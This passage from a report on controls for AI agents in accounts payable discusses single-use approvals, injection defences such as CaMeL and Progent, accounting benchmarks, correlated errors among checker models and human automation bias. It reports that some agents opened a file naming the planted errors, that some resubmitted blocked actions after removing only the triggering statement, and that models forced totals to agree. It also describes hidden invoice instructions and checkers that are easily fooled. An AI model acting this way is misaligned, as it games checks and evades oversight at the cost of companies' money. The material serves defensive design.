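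An approval should also work only once. Otherwise an agent, or a thief who controls it, could submit payment 1042 again the following week. The vendor, account, amount and invoice number would all match the approval, so the supplier would receive a second $12,600. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. After Jing made approvals single-use, the system blocked all of them. For payments, the gate should mark the approval as used before it contacts the bank, so that two copies sent at the same moment can't both succeed.

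Tying the approval to the payment causes some inconvenience, because the manager has to approve the payment again if the supplier grants a $100 discount on Wednesday. Automatically allowing small reductions in the amount is probably safe as long as the account number stays fixed. Tying the approval to the payment also doesn't help if the manager approved the wrong account on Tuesday, so the call to the vendor has to come before the approval.

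### Keeping the invoice from choosing the payee

CaMeL and Progent are designed to reduce the effect of deception by restricting what a document can influence. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts values from the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so a rule can block any payment whose account number came from an invoice.

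An accounts payable clerk might ask such a system to prepare payments for this week's invoices. The first model's program would extract the invoice number and amount, look up the vendor's account number in the master file, and draft the payment. Hidden text telling the agent to forward the email, like the text in the October campaign, would have no effect because the program has no forwarding step. A hostile invoice could still supply a wrong amount or a false invoice number, so the gate would have to check both against the purchase order.

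Progent is less strict. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values, and ordinary software enforces them. The model can also revise the rules while the agent works, which keeps the agent useful but gives an attacker a chance to influence them. This may be why some attacks got through in the banking tests, including 10.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

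Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, the stricter design. On the 57 errands that Ma and colleagues tested across three domains, GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% with no defence, 73.7% with Progent and 52.6% with CaMeL. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 66.7%, 63.2% and 26.3%. Progent reduced completion much more on a second benchmark, which had more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate there fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on those tasks because they would have had to write extensive rules for each domain.

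Part of this loss is due to the kind of errand. Someone who asks a personal assistant to pay the bill in a file has no other record of the payee's account, so a rule against taking the account from the file blocks the payment the user wants. ROPE, a newer system by several of the same researchers, traces where each sensitive value came from, as CaMeL does. It stopped all the banking attacks on the three models in the table and completed 8, 9 and 13 errands, close to the results with no defence. Its designers helped run the test, so an independent trial would be welcome.

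Unlike the personal assistant's user, a company already keeps its vendors' account numbers in a file that invoices can't alter. It can therefore forbid the agent to take account numbers from documents and still pay nearly every genuine bill. The exceptions are bills from new vendors and from vendors that have changed banks, which should go to a person anyway.

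## Accounting benchmarks: how reliable reconciliations and anomaly flags are

Under the permission table, an agent may draft reconciliations, flag anomalies and propose payments. How safe this is depends on how often agents make mistakes in ordinary accounting work when nobody is attacking them, and on how easy those mistakes are to notice.

### Month end at ten invented companies

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten synthetic companies. Mercor, which sells training data for AI models, built the benchmark with Ramp, which makes finance software. It is separate from *APEX*, the test of spending policies. The paper mentions an earlier benchmark, Penrose's AccountingBench (2025), which compared agents with a human accountant at closing the books of one real software company.

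For APEX-Accounting, 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks, solved them, and wrote about 14 marking criteria for each. Sixty-one tasks were reconciliations. The others involved entering items such as vendor bills, explaining departures from budget, or working out which costs belonged to the month. An agent received a short request with no list of files and had to find the seven or eight that mattered. Each model tried every task eight times. Another language model marked the work, and its marks matched those of human experts on 97.1% of criteria.

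| Model | Criteria met, all tasks | Criteria met, reconciliations | Tasks fully correct, one attempt | Fully correct at least once in eight | Fully correct all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 59.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 52.8% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 55.3% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 53.2% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
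| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 44.1% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 47.4% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 40.5% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 34.6% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 28.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

The scoring in the last three columns is strict, so one minor omission is enough to fail a task. The reconciliation column is worrying by itself, because the best model missed about two in five criteria. A reviewer who doesn't know which ones it missed has to check them all.

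These scores probably understate how well agents do routine work. The experts first wrote 599 tasks, on which leading models scored consistently high, and Benchek and colleagues kept only the hardest companies and tasks. Those are much harder than matching a clean invoice to its order. The researchers also removed 24 tasks with incomplete information, where the right response was to ask a question or decline. So the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent stops to ask when it should, which is important in accounts payable.

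Tools modelled on Ramp's own raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points, although Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) stress in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that this wasn't a test of Ramp's finished product. For some models, a larger budget made more difference than the tools did. Fable 5 met 11.8% of criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with a budget of $50, of which it spent about $32. That $32 would pay a bookkeeper for about 40 minutes, so the saving disappears quickly if somebody has to redo the work.

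Newer models do better. The leaders in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* are Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, too close together to rank. The leaderboard now uses 100 tasks instead of 160, which may explain some of the rise from 56.4%. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first attempt. A reviewer in late 2026 will find fewer mistakes in a draft than in July, but should still expect some.

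### Drafts that look finished

The mistakes are often hard to see. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor runs by the three best models. Errors of reasoning caused between 59% and 79% of each model's failures, usually when the model already had the right documents open, and misuse of tools caused none. In one run, Fable 5 accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. No attacker had planted that false approval. In seven runs, the model worked out the correct result and later dropped or contradicted it.

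In one reconciliation from the public sample, Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare a law firm's list of client advances with its ledger. Client advances are costs the firm pays on a client's behalf and recovers later, and they belong in a separate account until then. The list and the ledger both showed $0.00, so the model reported that they agreed and suggested only relabelling some small items. But both balances were zero only because the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of in that account. The model took the zero balances as evidence that nothing was wrong, and it never opened the document that settled how to treat the fees.

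Checks that an agent builds for itself offer little protection. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked 20 agents to build 101 financial spreadsheets, a test called MBABench-2.0. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, which were graded on ease of review as well as correct figures. When the final figures were wrong, the cause was a misread instruction in 44% of cases and poor professional judgement in 28%. One agent, told to pay salaries in two instalments, paid the full monthly salary each time.

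In a Grok 4.6 spreadsheet, an overall status cell showed "OK" unless one of the checks below it showed "FAIL", so it stayed "OK" even when a check broke and returned an error message. Poeltl and colleagues found the same fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents. Ordinary software outside the agent's worksheet should therefore calculate whether a reconciliation balances.

### Pricing a miss and a false alarm

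Benchmark scores treat one missed criterion much like another, but a missed fraud and a needless query cost a company very different amounts. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, put both in money. Their software creates a year of records for an invented Brazilian company, with invoices, a ledger, scanned documents and tax filings, and plants errors for an agent or a program to find. The loss from an audit is

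L = Σ E(d) + c × n,

where the sum covers every planted error d that the audit missed, n is the number of false findings, and c is the cost of chasing one, set at R$250. E(d) is the expected penalty under Brazilian law:

- For a filing with a faulty layout, 0.5% of the company's annual revenue.
- For a wrong or missing transaction, 5% of its value, up to 1% of annual revenue.
- For an error that takes judgement to spot, such as a tax credit on goods that don't qualify, 1.75 × v × p. Here v is the value involved, the factor 1.75 adds a 75% fine, and p is the chance that the tax authority acts.

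Under the central assumption that p is 15%, missing a R$40,000 error of the last kind costs 0.15 × 1.75 × R$40,000 = R$10,500, as much as 42 false findings.

The first experiment covered 30 companies, each with one error that fixed rules could detect and one that needed judgement. Doing nothing cost an average of R$24,360 per company. The rules cost R$9,140, an agent running on a Gemini model R$12,331, and one running on DeepSeek V4 Pro R$13,955. (The Gemini agent's deficit was within the margin of error.)

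The rules caught 93.3% of the routine errors but could not find any that needed judgement. The Gemini agent caught 57.8% of each kind, so compared with the rules it lost more on routine errors than it gained on difficult ones. It could have run the same rules as one of its tools, but in about two runs in five the agents used up their 60 permitted tool calls without reporting anything. Running the rules every time and adding the Gemini agent's findings would have reduced the loss to R$5,073.

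Theodoro and Theodoro disclose a serious flaw in these figures. The agents could open a file that named the types of error planted, and they did so in most of the audited runs. The leak makes the 57.8% unreliable, but it can't explain why the agents failed to beat the rules, since it should have helped them. With the leak closed, an agent on a cheaper model, GLM-5.3 Flash, cost R$35,155 per company on another set of 30 companies, compared with R$15,719 for the rules.

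A later experiment used 60 new companies with badly scanned documents and a longer list of rules:

| Method | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| No audit | R$26,430 |
| Agent with the original, shorter rules | R$7,458 |
| Longer rules, ordinary text recognition | R$4,514 |
| Longer rules, then an agent looking for more | R$3,835 |
| Longer rules, after software straightened the scans | R$2,059 |
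| Longer rules, after a model transcribed each page | R$682 |

In the combined system in the fourth row, the agent added 9 true findings and 123 false ones. The true findings saved about R$71,500 in expected penalties, or R$581 per false finding, so the agent was worth using only if investigating a false finding cost less than R$581. At R$250 per false finding, the combined system cost slightly less on average than the rules alone, though the margin of error included zero. The lower average came from a few large findings, and the combined system cost more at 45 of the 60 companies. At R$1,500 per false finding, the rules alone were clearly cheaper.

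There were things for the agent to find, since the same rules with better transcripts did better at 27 of the companies. Its instructions may have encouraged the false findings by stating that a rejected finding carried no penalty. Nobody checked the 123 by hand, so some may have been reasonable queries.

The same model was far more useful as a transcriber. After it read each page once and wrote out the text, the rules found 121 of the 123 planted errors, as many as they found with perfect text. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agent, which saw smaller images and could look at them only a limited number of times. Still, the result supports having a model read the invoices and ordinary software check them.

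Theodoro and Theodoro call all these results exploratory. Their reference program failed to confirm two of the 123 planted errors, so the criteria they had set in advance ruled out any firm conclusion from the 60 companies. They tested one inexpensive model with one prompt, once per company, and had no human accountant for comparison. The detection rules also share a list of keywords with the program that plants the errors, so their near-perfect score is partly circular.

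To test this, they changed the wording of some errors after finalizing the rules. On 30 companies with clean scans, an agent now beat the rules by R$7,514 per company. The whole margin came from delivery stamps with the month spelled out, a format the rules couldn't parse. Where the wording had changed, the agent found 20 of 45 errors and the rules found none. Fixed rules can evidently fail without warning when a format changes, so a company should retest its rules when a large vendor redesigns its invoices.

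### Ten frauds in 10,000 invoices

False alarms are a bigger problem in payments than in these experiments, because fraud is much rarer than the planted errors. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent invoices and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 fraudulent invoices and about 200 honest ones, so only about 4.3% of the flagged invoices would be fraudulent.

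Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% of invoices correctly, compared with about 98% for this one. The company should ask a supplier for the share of frauds its detector misses, the share of legitimate invoices it wrongly flags, and the number of frauds in the test. The number of frauds matters because a detector that caught nine of ten known frauds could have a true detection rate as low as about 55%.

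A 4.3% hit rate can still be worthwhile. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, worth about $7.50, all 209 cost under $1,600, less than one stolen payment of $3,800. The harder decision is where to set the threshold. The strict and loose settings below are invented for illustration:

| Setting | Frauds flagged | Honest invoices flagged | Cost of false flags per additional fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
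| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 7 | 20 | $21 |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 | 200 | $675 |
| Loose: catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 10 | 999 | $6,000 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches two more frauds but adds 180 false flags, which is worthwhile if a typical fraud costs $3,800. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches one more fraud but adds about 800 false flags, which is worthwhile for a $48,000 invoice but not for a $3,800 one. The threshold should therefore depend on the amount at risk, with large payments flagged on weaker suspicion. In general, a flag is worth raising when the chance of fraud multiplied by the likely loss exceeds the cost of checking.

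The calculation assumes that the reviewer gives the two-hundredth flag as much attention as the first, which is doubtful. That is a reason to choose a somewhat stricter setting than the arithmetic suggests, and to use fixed rules for checks with a definite answer, such as whether an invoice number is a duplicate or an account number differs from the vendor master file.

The tenth fraud is among the 9,791 invoices the agent did not flag. The absence of a flag should never count as a check, so the policy gate should apply the same tests to flagged and unflagged invoices.

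### A reconciliation that someone can review

An agent that reports "the bank account reconciles" has given the reviewer nothing to review. A usable draft shows both balances, every matched item, every difference, and a link from each line to its source. Suppose the previous month's reconciliation left nothing open, and the agent compares the ledger with the bank statement at November 30:

| Item | Ledger | Bank | Bank minus ledger | Source and status |
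|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing balance | $184,250 | $196,110 | $11,860 | Ledger report; statement direct from the bank |
| Cloud vendor | −$3,800 | −$3,800 | $0 | Payment record and bank line; matched |
| Packaging supplier | −$12,600 | None | $12,600 | Payment record; cleared the bank on December 2 |
| Bank fee | None | −$90 | −$90 | Bank line; a person needs to enter it in the ledger |
| Unknown debit | None | −$650 | −$650 | Bank line; unexplained, assigned to a named clerk |

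The cloud payment is an example of a couple of hundred matched items, each on its own line. The three differences add up to $11,860, the full gap between the two balances, and include $650 that nobody can explain. For payments, the software should also compare account numbers, since a diverted payment still matches by amount.

The documents a model cites for each ledger entry need checking too. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for invented businesses, and asked for ledger entries, the documents supporting each entry, and a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. In a closer study of Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citing lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing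 the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points.

These were older models, but the remedy takes little work. Software can give the agent only the records for the relevant period and account, then check that each linked record has the same vendor, date and amount as the line that cites it. A reviewer can open the links for the differences and for a sample of the matches.

The law firm's two zeros show a limit of the form, since a reconciliation compares only what is in the two records. The draft should also list the documents the agent opened, so that a reviewer who knows the business can notice if an important one is missing. Even then, everyone may miss a cost recorded in the wrong account.

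### Leaving the difference open

The agent could make the table above balance by proposing a $650 entry for "miscellaneous bank charges", and the reviewer would then have less reason to ask about the debit. But if the debit was a thief testing the account, the company's books would now list the theft as an expense. An agent that learns from past entries might classify another $650 debit next month the same way.

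Leaving a difference open in a reconciliation keeps its amount and date visible until somebody explains it. The size of the difference isn't a good guide to its importance. A net difference of $650 could be a stolen payment of $12,600 and an unrecorded receipt of $11,950, and a single invented entry to clear the $650 would hide both.

Tumpati and colleagues used software to recalculate the balance sheet from a model's own entries and report to the model where its figures differed, for example that current assets were $2,800 too low. The model then had one chance to revise. The share of balance sheets that were exactly correct rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models.

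In 23 of the 143 test cases, however, the documents contradicted each other, and the right answer was to report the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet. After the feedback, correct reports of contradictions fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With so few cases, the drop for Gemini 3 Flash could be chance, but the drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 is about 12 cases. Tumpati and colleagues think that showing the models a difference in the totals pushed them to make the totals agree rather than question the documents. They didn't count invented entries separately.

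The order of the checks probably matters. The agent should first look for contradictions in the documents and save its findings where it can't delete them, before checking whether the totals agree. "Unexplained" should be an acceptable answer, and an explanation without a source should count as unexplained. Since the agent can't post corrections, the $650 stays in the draft until the named clerk has called the bank. If the clerk finds the charge was genuine, a person enters it in December with the bank's reply attached.

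## Experiments on separate verification by a second model, a rule or another record

An agent's mistakes in accounting work are often hard to see, and people don't have time to redo every draft. A second model can check the agent's recommendation before any money moves. The protection each extra checker adds depends on how often it is wrong and whether it is wrong about the same payments as the others.

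If two checkers each miss 10% of 1,000 bad payments and their misses are unrelated, the first misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those, so 10 get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the payments the first missed, 60 get past both. The second checker's miss rate across all 1,000 payments can still be 10%, so testing each checker separately won't reveal the difference.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad payments, the share that passes both is

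p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if the misses are unrelated. In the example the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%, so 60 joint misses correspond to a correlation of about 0.56. The total can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. When it reaches that rate, the weaker checker adds nothing.

A checker can be separate from the agent in four ways: the conversation it works in, the model it runs on, the records it consults, and its authority to refuse. It is useful to distinguish them because a checker can differ from the agent in only one.

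### A new conversation

The simplest check is to ask the agent, just after it has drafted a payment, whether the payment is correct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge their own work too favourably when asked in the same conversation. Across ten models, ratings of the same action tended to be higher in the conversation where the model had produced it than in a new one, and in the coding tests the difference was larger for bad work than for good.

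In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions when it reviewed the code in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the conversation where the leak had happened. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this bias. The bias was much weaker when models rated work by others, so a checker tested only on prepared examples may do worse on its own drafts than the test suggests.

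These tasks were mostly coding and email, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found only a small advantage for review in a new conversation, which could have been chance. Still, a new conversation costs almost nothing. It should contain the proposed payment and the records, but not the agent's conclusion that the payment is fine. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, reviewers that could see previous conclusions just confirmed them.

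### A different model

A model from another developer can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across developers, so choosing a more accurate checker won't necessarily make the check more independent.

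Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their 60% doesn't measure how often a second model misses what the first one missed. It is a different figure from the 60% in the example above.

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested eight models on 6,000 quiz and maths questions. When a model's first answer was wrong, asking it again with some randomness produced the same wrong answer in 41% to 77% of cases, depending on the type of question. A model from another family gave that wrong answer in 19% to 44% of cases. Using a different model therefore helps, but shared mistakes remain common.

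Chejarla also tried accepting an answer only if three attempts agreed: the original, the same model with a reworded prompt, and a model from another family. This rule accepted about 70% of the answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all answers. It still accepted 16% of the wrong answers.

In Song's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 longer pieces in Korean (code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks), each with five planted errors. Song ran 900 reviews under ten arrangements. One review by the same model in a new conversation plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the 150 errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model.

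The better result may be due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than to the use of two different models. On the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The scoring software also searched for Korean keywords, and in one run 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors those reviews found. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

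Adding more models brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. In general, k judges whose errors have an average correlation r are worth roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Some of the items were ambiguous even to people, so not every shared "error" was a clear mistake, whereas an incorrect account number is less open to debate.

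A company choosing a checking model should probably consider its accuracy before its developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, none about payments, by reading the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

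The formula explains why the gain is so small. If each checker misses 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint misses from about 42 in 1,000 to 33. Halving one checker's miss rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces them to about 29.

### Three models reading one forged invoice

Suppose a thief forges an invoice from a packaging supplier, with a new account number. The agent drafts a payment from the invoice, and three models from different developers each compare the draft with the invoice. All three correctly report that the account numbers match, so the money goes to the thief. A simple software check of the draft against the vendor master file would stop the payment.

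Checking a payment against different records matters more than gathering more opinions on it. Zanolini (2026) ran tests on payment approval in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* and found it better to count the separate sources behind the approvals than the approvals themselves, and to include a rule engine among the checkers.

Two records can also have the same origin, however separate they look in the accounting system:

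| Record | What it can confirm | When it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor master file | The payee and the account | A clerk took the account number from the same email as the invoice |
| Purchase order | That the company agreed to buy, and at what price | Someone created the order to fit the invoice |
| Receipt | That the goods or service arrived | The agent copied the quantity from the invoice |
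| Earlier invoices | The vendor's usual prices and account | The same thief sent those too |

The policy gate should therefore check who entered each record and when, as it does for purchase orders. Ideally, it would also check what they based the entry on.

A checker with access to separate records also has to consult them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports the experiment closest to finance in this section. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. It could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs (27/600) contained an error.

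Lijo told the reviewer how often the drafts were wrong, and the reviewer checked more when the stated rate was higher. When the stated rate was 2%, which was accurate, the reviewer looked up nothing in about three in four reviews. At 10% and above, the reviewer looked up all nine figures in every review. When Lijo said the rate was 3% but it was really 30%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when the reviewer knew the true rate.

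A warning didn't solve the problem. In another group of 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified but still checked nothing. Whenever the reviewer opened a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the failures came entirely from not checking the lines.

This was a small test of one model with planted errors, and a reviewer with different instructions might behave differently. The remedy is simple enough to adopt despite these limits. A company shouldn't tell its checker that the agent is 97% accurate or let the checker decide which records to open. Ordinary software can fetch the master file entry, the order and the receipt for every payment and give them to the checker.

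### The authority to refuse

The policy gate should refuse any payment that lacks the checker's approval, because an objection that only appears in a log doesn't stop the payment. The checker also has to use its authority. In an experiment by Anthropic, an AI agent called Claudius ran a shop and kept giving customers discounts and free items. Anthropic added an AI "chief executive", Seymour, whose approval Claudius needed for all financial decisions.

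Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the approved requests were reasonable, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that Seymour was too lenient. But the experiment suggests that a model assigned to limit another model's generosity can have the same tendency.

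Repeated attempts also weaken a refusal. If a checker wrongly approves a bad payment 10% of the time, and its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, an agent that can submit the payment three times has about a 27% chance of getting it through. When Chejarla repeated checks on the same questions, the decision to accept or refuse changed in 5.2% of cases. A refusal should therefore stay in force until a person lifts it.

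### Rules, then a model, then a person

A sensible check of a proposed payment has three steps:

1. The policy gate compares the payee, account number and amount with the vendor master file, the purchase order and the receipt. Any mismatch stops the payment.
2. A model reads what passed, in a new conversation and with read-only access, and looks for problems that no rule covers. It can stop a payment, but it can't release one that a rule has stopped.
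3. A person decides whenever a rule or the model disagrees with the agent.

The rules come first because they are cheap and give the same answer every time, and nobody can talk them into an exception. The person comes last because people have the least time. With four invoices, the results might look like this:

| Invoice | Rules | Model | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,600 for packaging, with an account number that differs from the file | Stop | Not needed | A person starts the bank-detail procedure |
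| $2,900 for a repair, with an order and a receipt | Pass | Stop: it describes the same visit as last month's invoice | A person asks the site manager |
| $5,200 for cartons, at a higher price that the order already includes | Pass | Stop: unusual price | A person sees the order and releases it |
| $3,800 for cloud services | Pass | Pass | The payment goes on to normal approval |

The model is useful for the repair invoice, which a rule for detecting duplicates would miss because the invoice number is new. The problem with the cartons is a drawback of using the model.

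Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, measured what each layer adds, but in hospital paperwork rather than finance. Six agents wrote summaries and updated records for invented patients. Some files contained a misleading document, such as a letter naming the wrong side of the body.

| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
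| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and a model checker | 13.2% |

The gain from the rules alone could have been due to chance, but the further gain from the model was probably real. About two thirds of the actions the combined system blocked were harmless. In a smaller trial with two of the agents, using a stronger model as the checker did not reduce errors further.

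Even with both the model checker and the rules in place, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The checker had access to every document the agent did, including the misleading one, and the rules couldn't test whether a plausible statement was medically correct. In accounts payable, the vendor master file can at least show which account number is correct, provided nobody has corrupted it.

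The study also supports sending blocked actions to a person. Eminovic and colleagues let agents revise a blocked action and try again. In 41 of the 170 runs where the system had rightly blocked something, a serious error remained at the end. Some agents removed only the statement that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

Letting any checker stop a payment lengthens the queue. If the rules wrongly stop 2% of honest invoices and the model wrongly stops 5% of the rest, a company with 200 invoices a month has about 14 false alarms to clear. A majority vote would shorten the queue, but two models that had seen only the forged invoice could outvote the rule that checked the master file. If the queue gets too long, it is better to limit the reasons for which the model can stop a payment. The company can use its own records to decide this, by counting how many real problems the model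 found that the rules had passed, and how many payments it stopped needlessly.

The company can also directly measure how often both checkers miss the same faulty payment, by running invented payments with known faults through both in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. If each checker misses 10 of 100 faulty payments and their errors are unrelated, about one payment should get past both. If six do, that is a clear warning that the checkers tend to miss the same faults. Someone who didn't write the rules should choose some of the faults, or the test will make the rules look more effective than they are.

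Past payments are less useful for finding errors that two models share, because nobody knows for certain which payments were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. A tester can ask two models separately whether an invoice bills for new work, and then whether it repeats an earlier bill. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, and the tester can see this without knowing the right answer. The method can't detect shared errors when the models are consistently wrong. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, it reveals six of ten shared errors.

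### When every record agrees

Suppose an operations manager enters a purchase order for $3,800 of consulting from Northside Consulting, a registered company that secretly belongs to the manager's brother. The company passed the new-vendor checks months ago. The manager confirms that the work took place, and the invoice arrives a week later. The payee, account and amount all match, and the order predates the invoice, so a model reviewing the file would find nothing unusual.

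Every checker correctly finds that the records agree, but they agree because the manager made them. Adding another model wouldn't help, and neither would adding another record that the manager could write. A model might notice that Northside's invoices have consecutive numbers, but a careful thief will skip some numbers. Honest mistakes can pass in the same way. If a buyer orders cartons at $83 a box when the agreed price was $38, and the vendor bills the price on the order, the order and the invoice will match.

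To catch the false order, the company needs evidence that the manager doesn't control. Someone other than the person who ordered the consulting could confirm that it happened, for example by asking to see the consultant's report. Whoever is responsible for the department's budget could also ask what the $3,800 was for.

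## Studies of human approvers

Many payment checks end with a person, who either decides what happens to a payment that a rule or model has stopped or gives final approval. That approval protects the company's money only if the person would have refused a bad payment.

An approver who spends 30 seconds on each of 400 proposals a day needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, not counting calls to vendors. Thirty seconds is enough to compare a name and an amount with the order, but not to read a contract. At five minutes each, the same proposals would take about 33 hours, a full day's work for four people.

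Most experiments on how well people review AI output have used participants from outside finance and accounting. The studies below include some finance managers and accountants, along with crowdworkers, teachers, pathology experts and programmers, but none tested people approving real payments.

### Which errors reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the original study, reports more mixed results.

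The participants were crowdworkers who each looked at ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

People who had to supply the right figure let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work made them less willing to object, whether or not they had good reason to. In accounts payable, a needless objection may lead to a phone call, while a missed one may cost $48,000. A screen that takes one click to approve but requires a written explanation to reject therefore discourages the objections that prevent large losses. Putting a payment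 on hold should also take one click.

The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that did not follow a definition in the instructions. If the same pattern holds for payments, an approver would probably notice $38,000 in place of $3,800 but could easily miss a bill for work that the contract already includes. Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though it was only £0.75.

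Beck and colleagues presented every figure as the AI's, so their experiment can't show whether people trust an AI more than a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work, with every answer already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade that was three points out of ten too low or too high. When the proposed grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they believed an AI had proposed it. When the proposed grade was too high, the label made no clear difference. Teachers who saw the low grade were still about 1.5 points off on average with either label, although they only had to count the correct answers.

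Specialists doing familiar work may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes seven studies in which experts did tasks from their own field. Three found much less automation bias than studies of crowdworkers did, and four found none.

AI advice can still mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. They switched to the AI's side of a threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of those cases, about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

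### Finance managers and accountants

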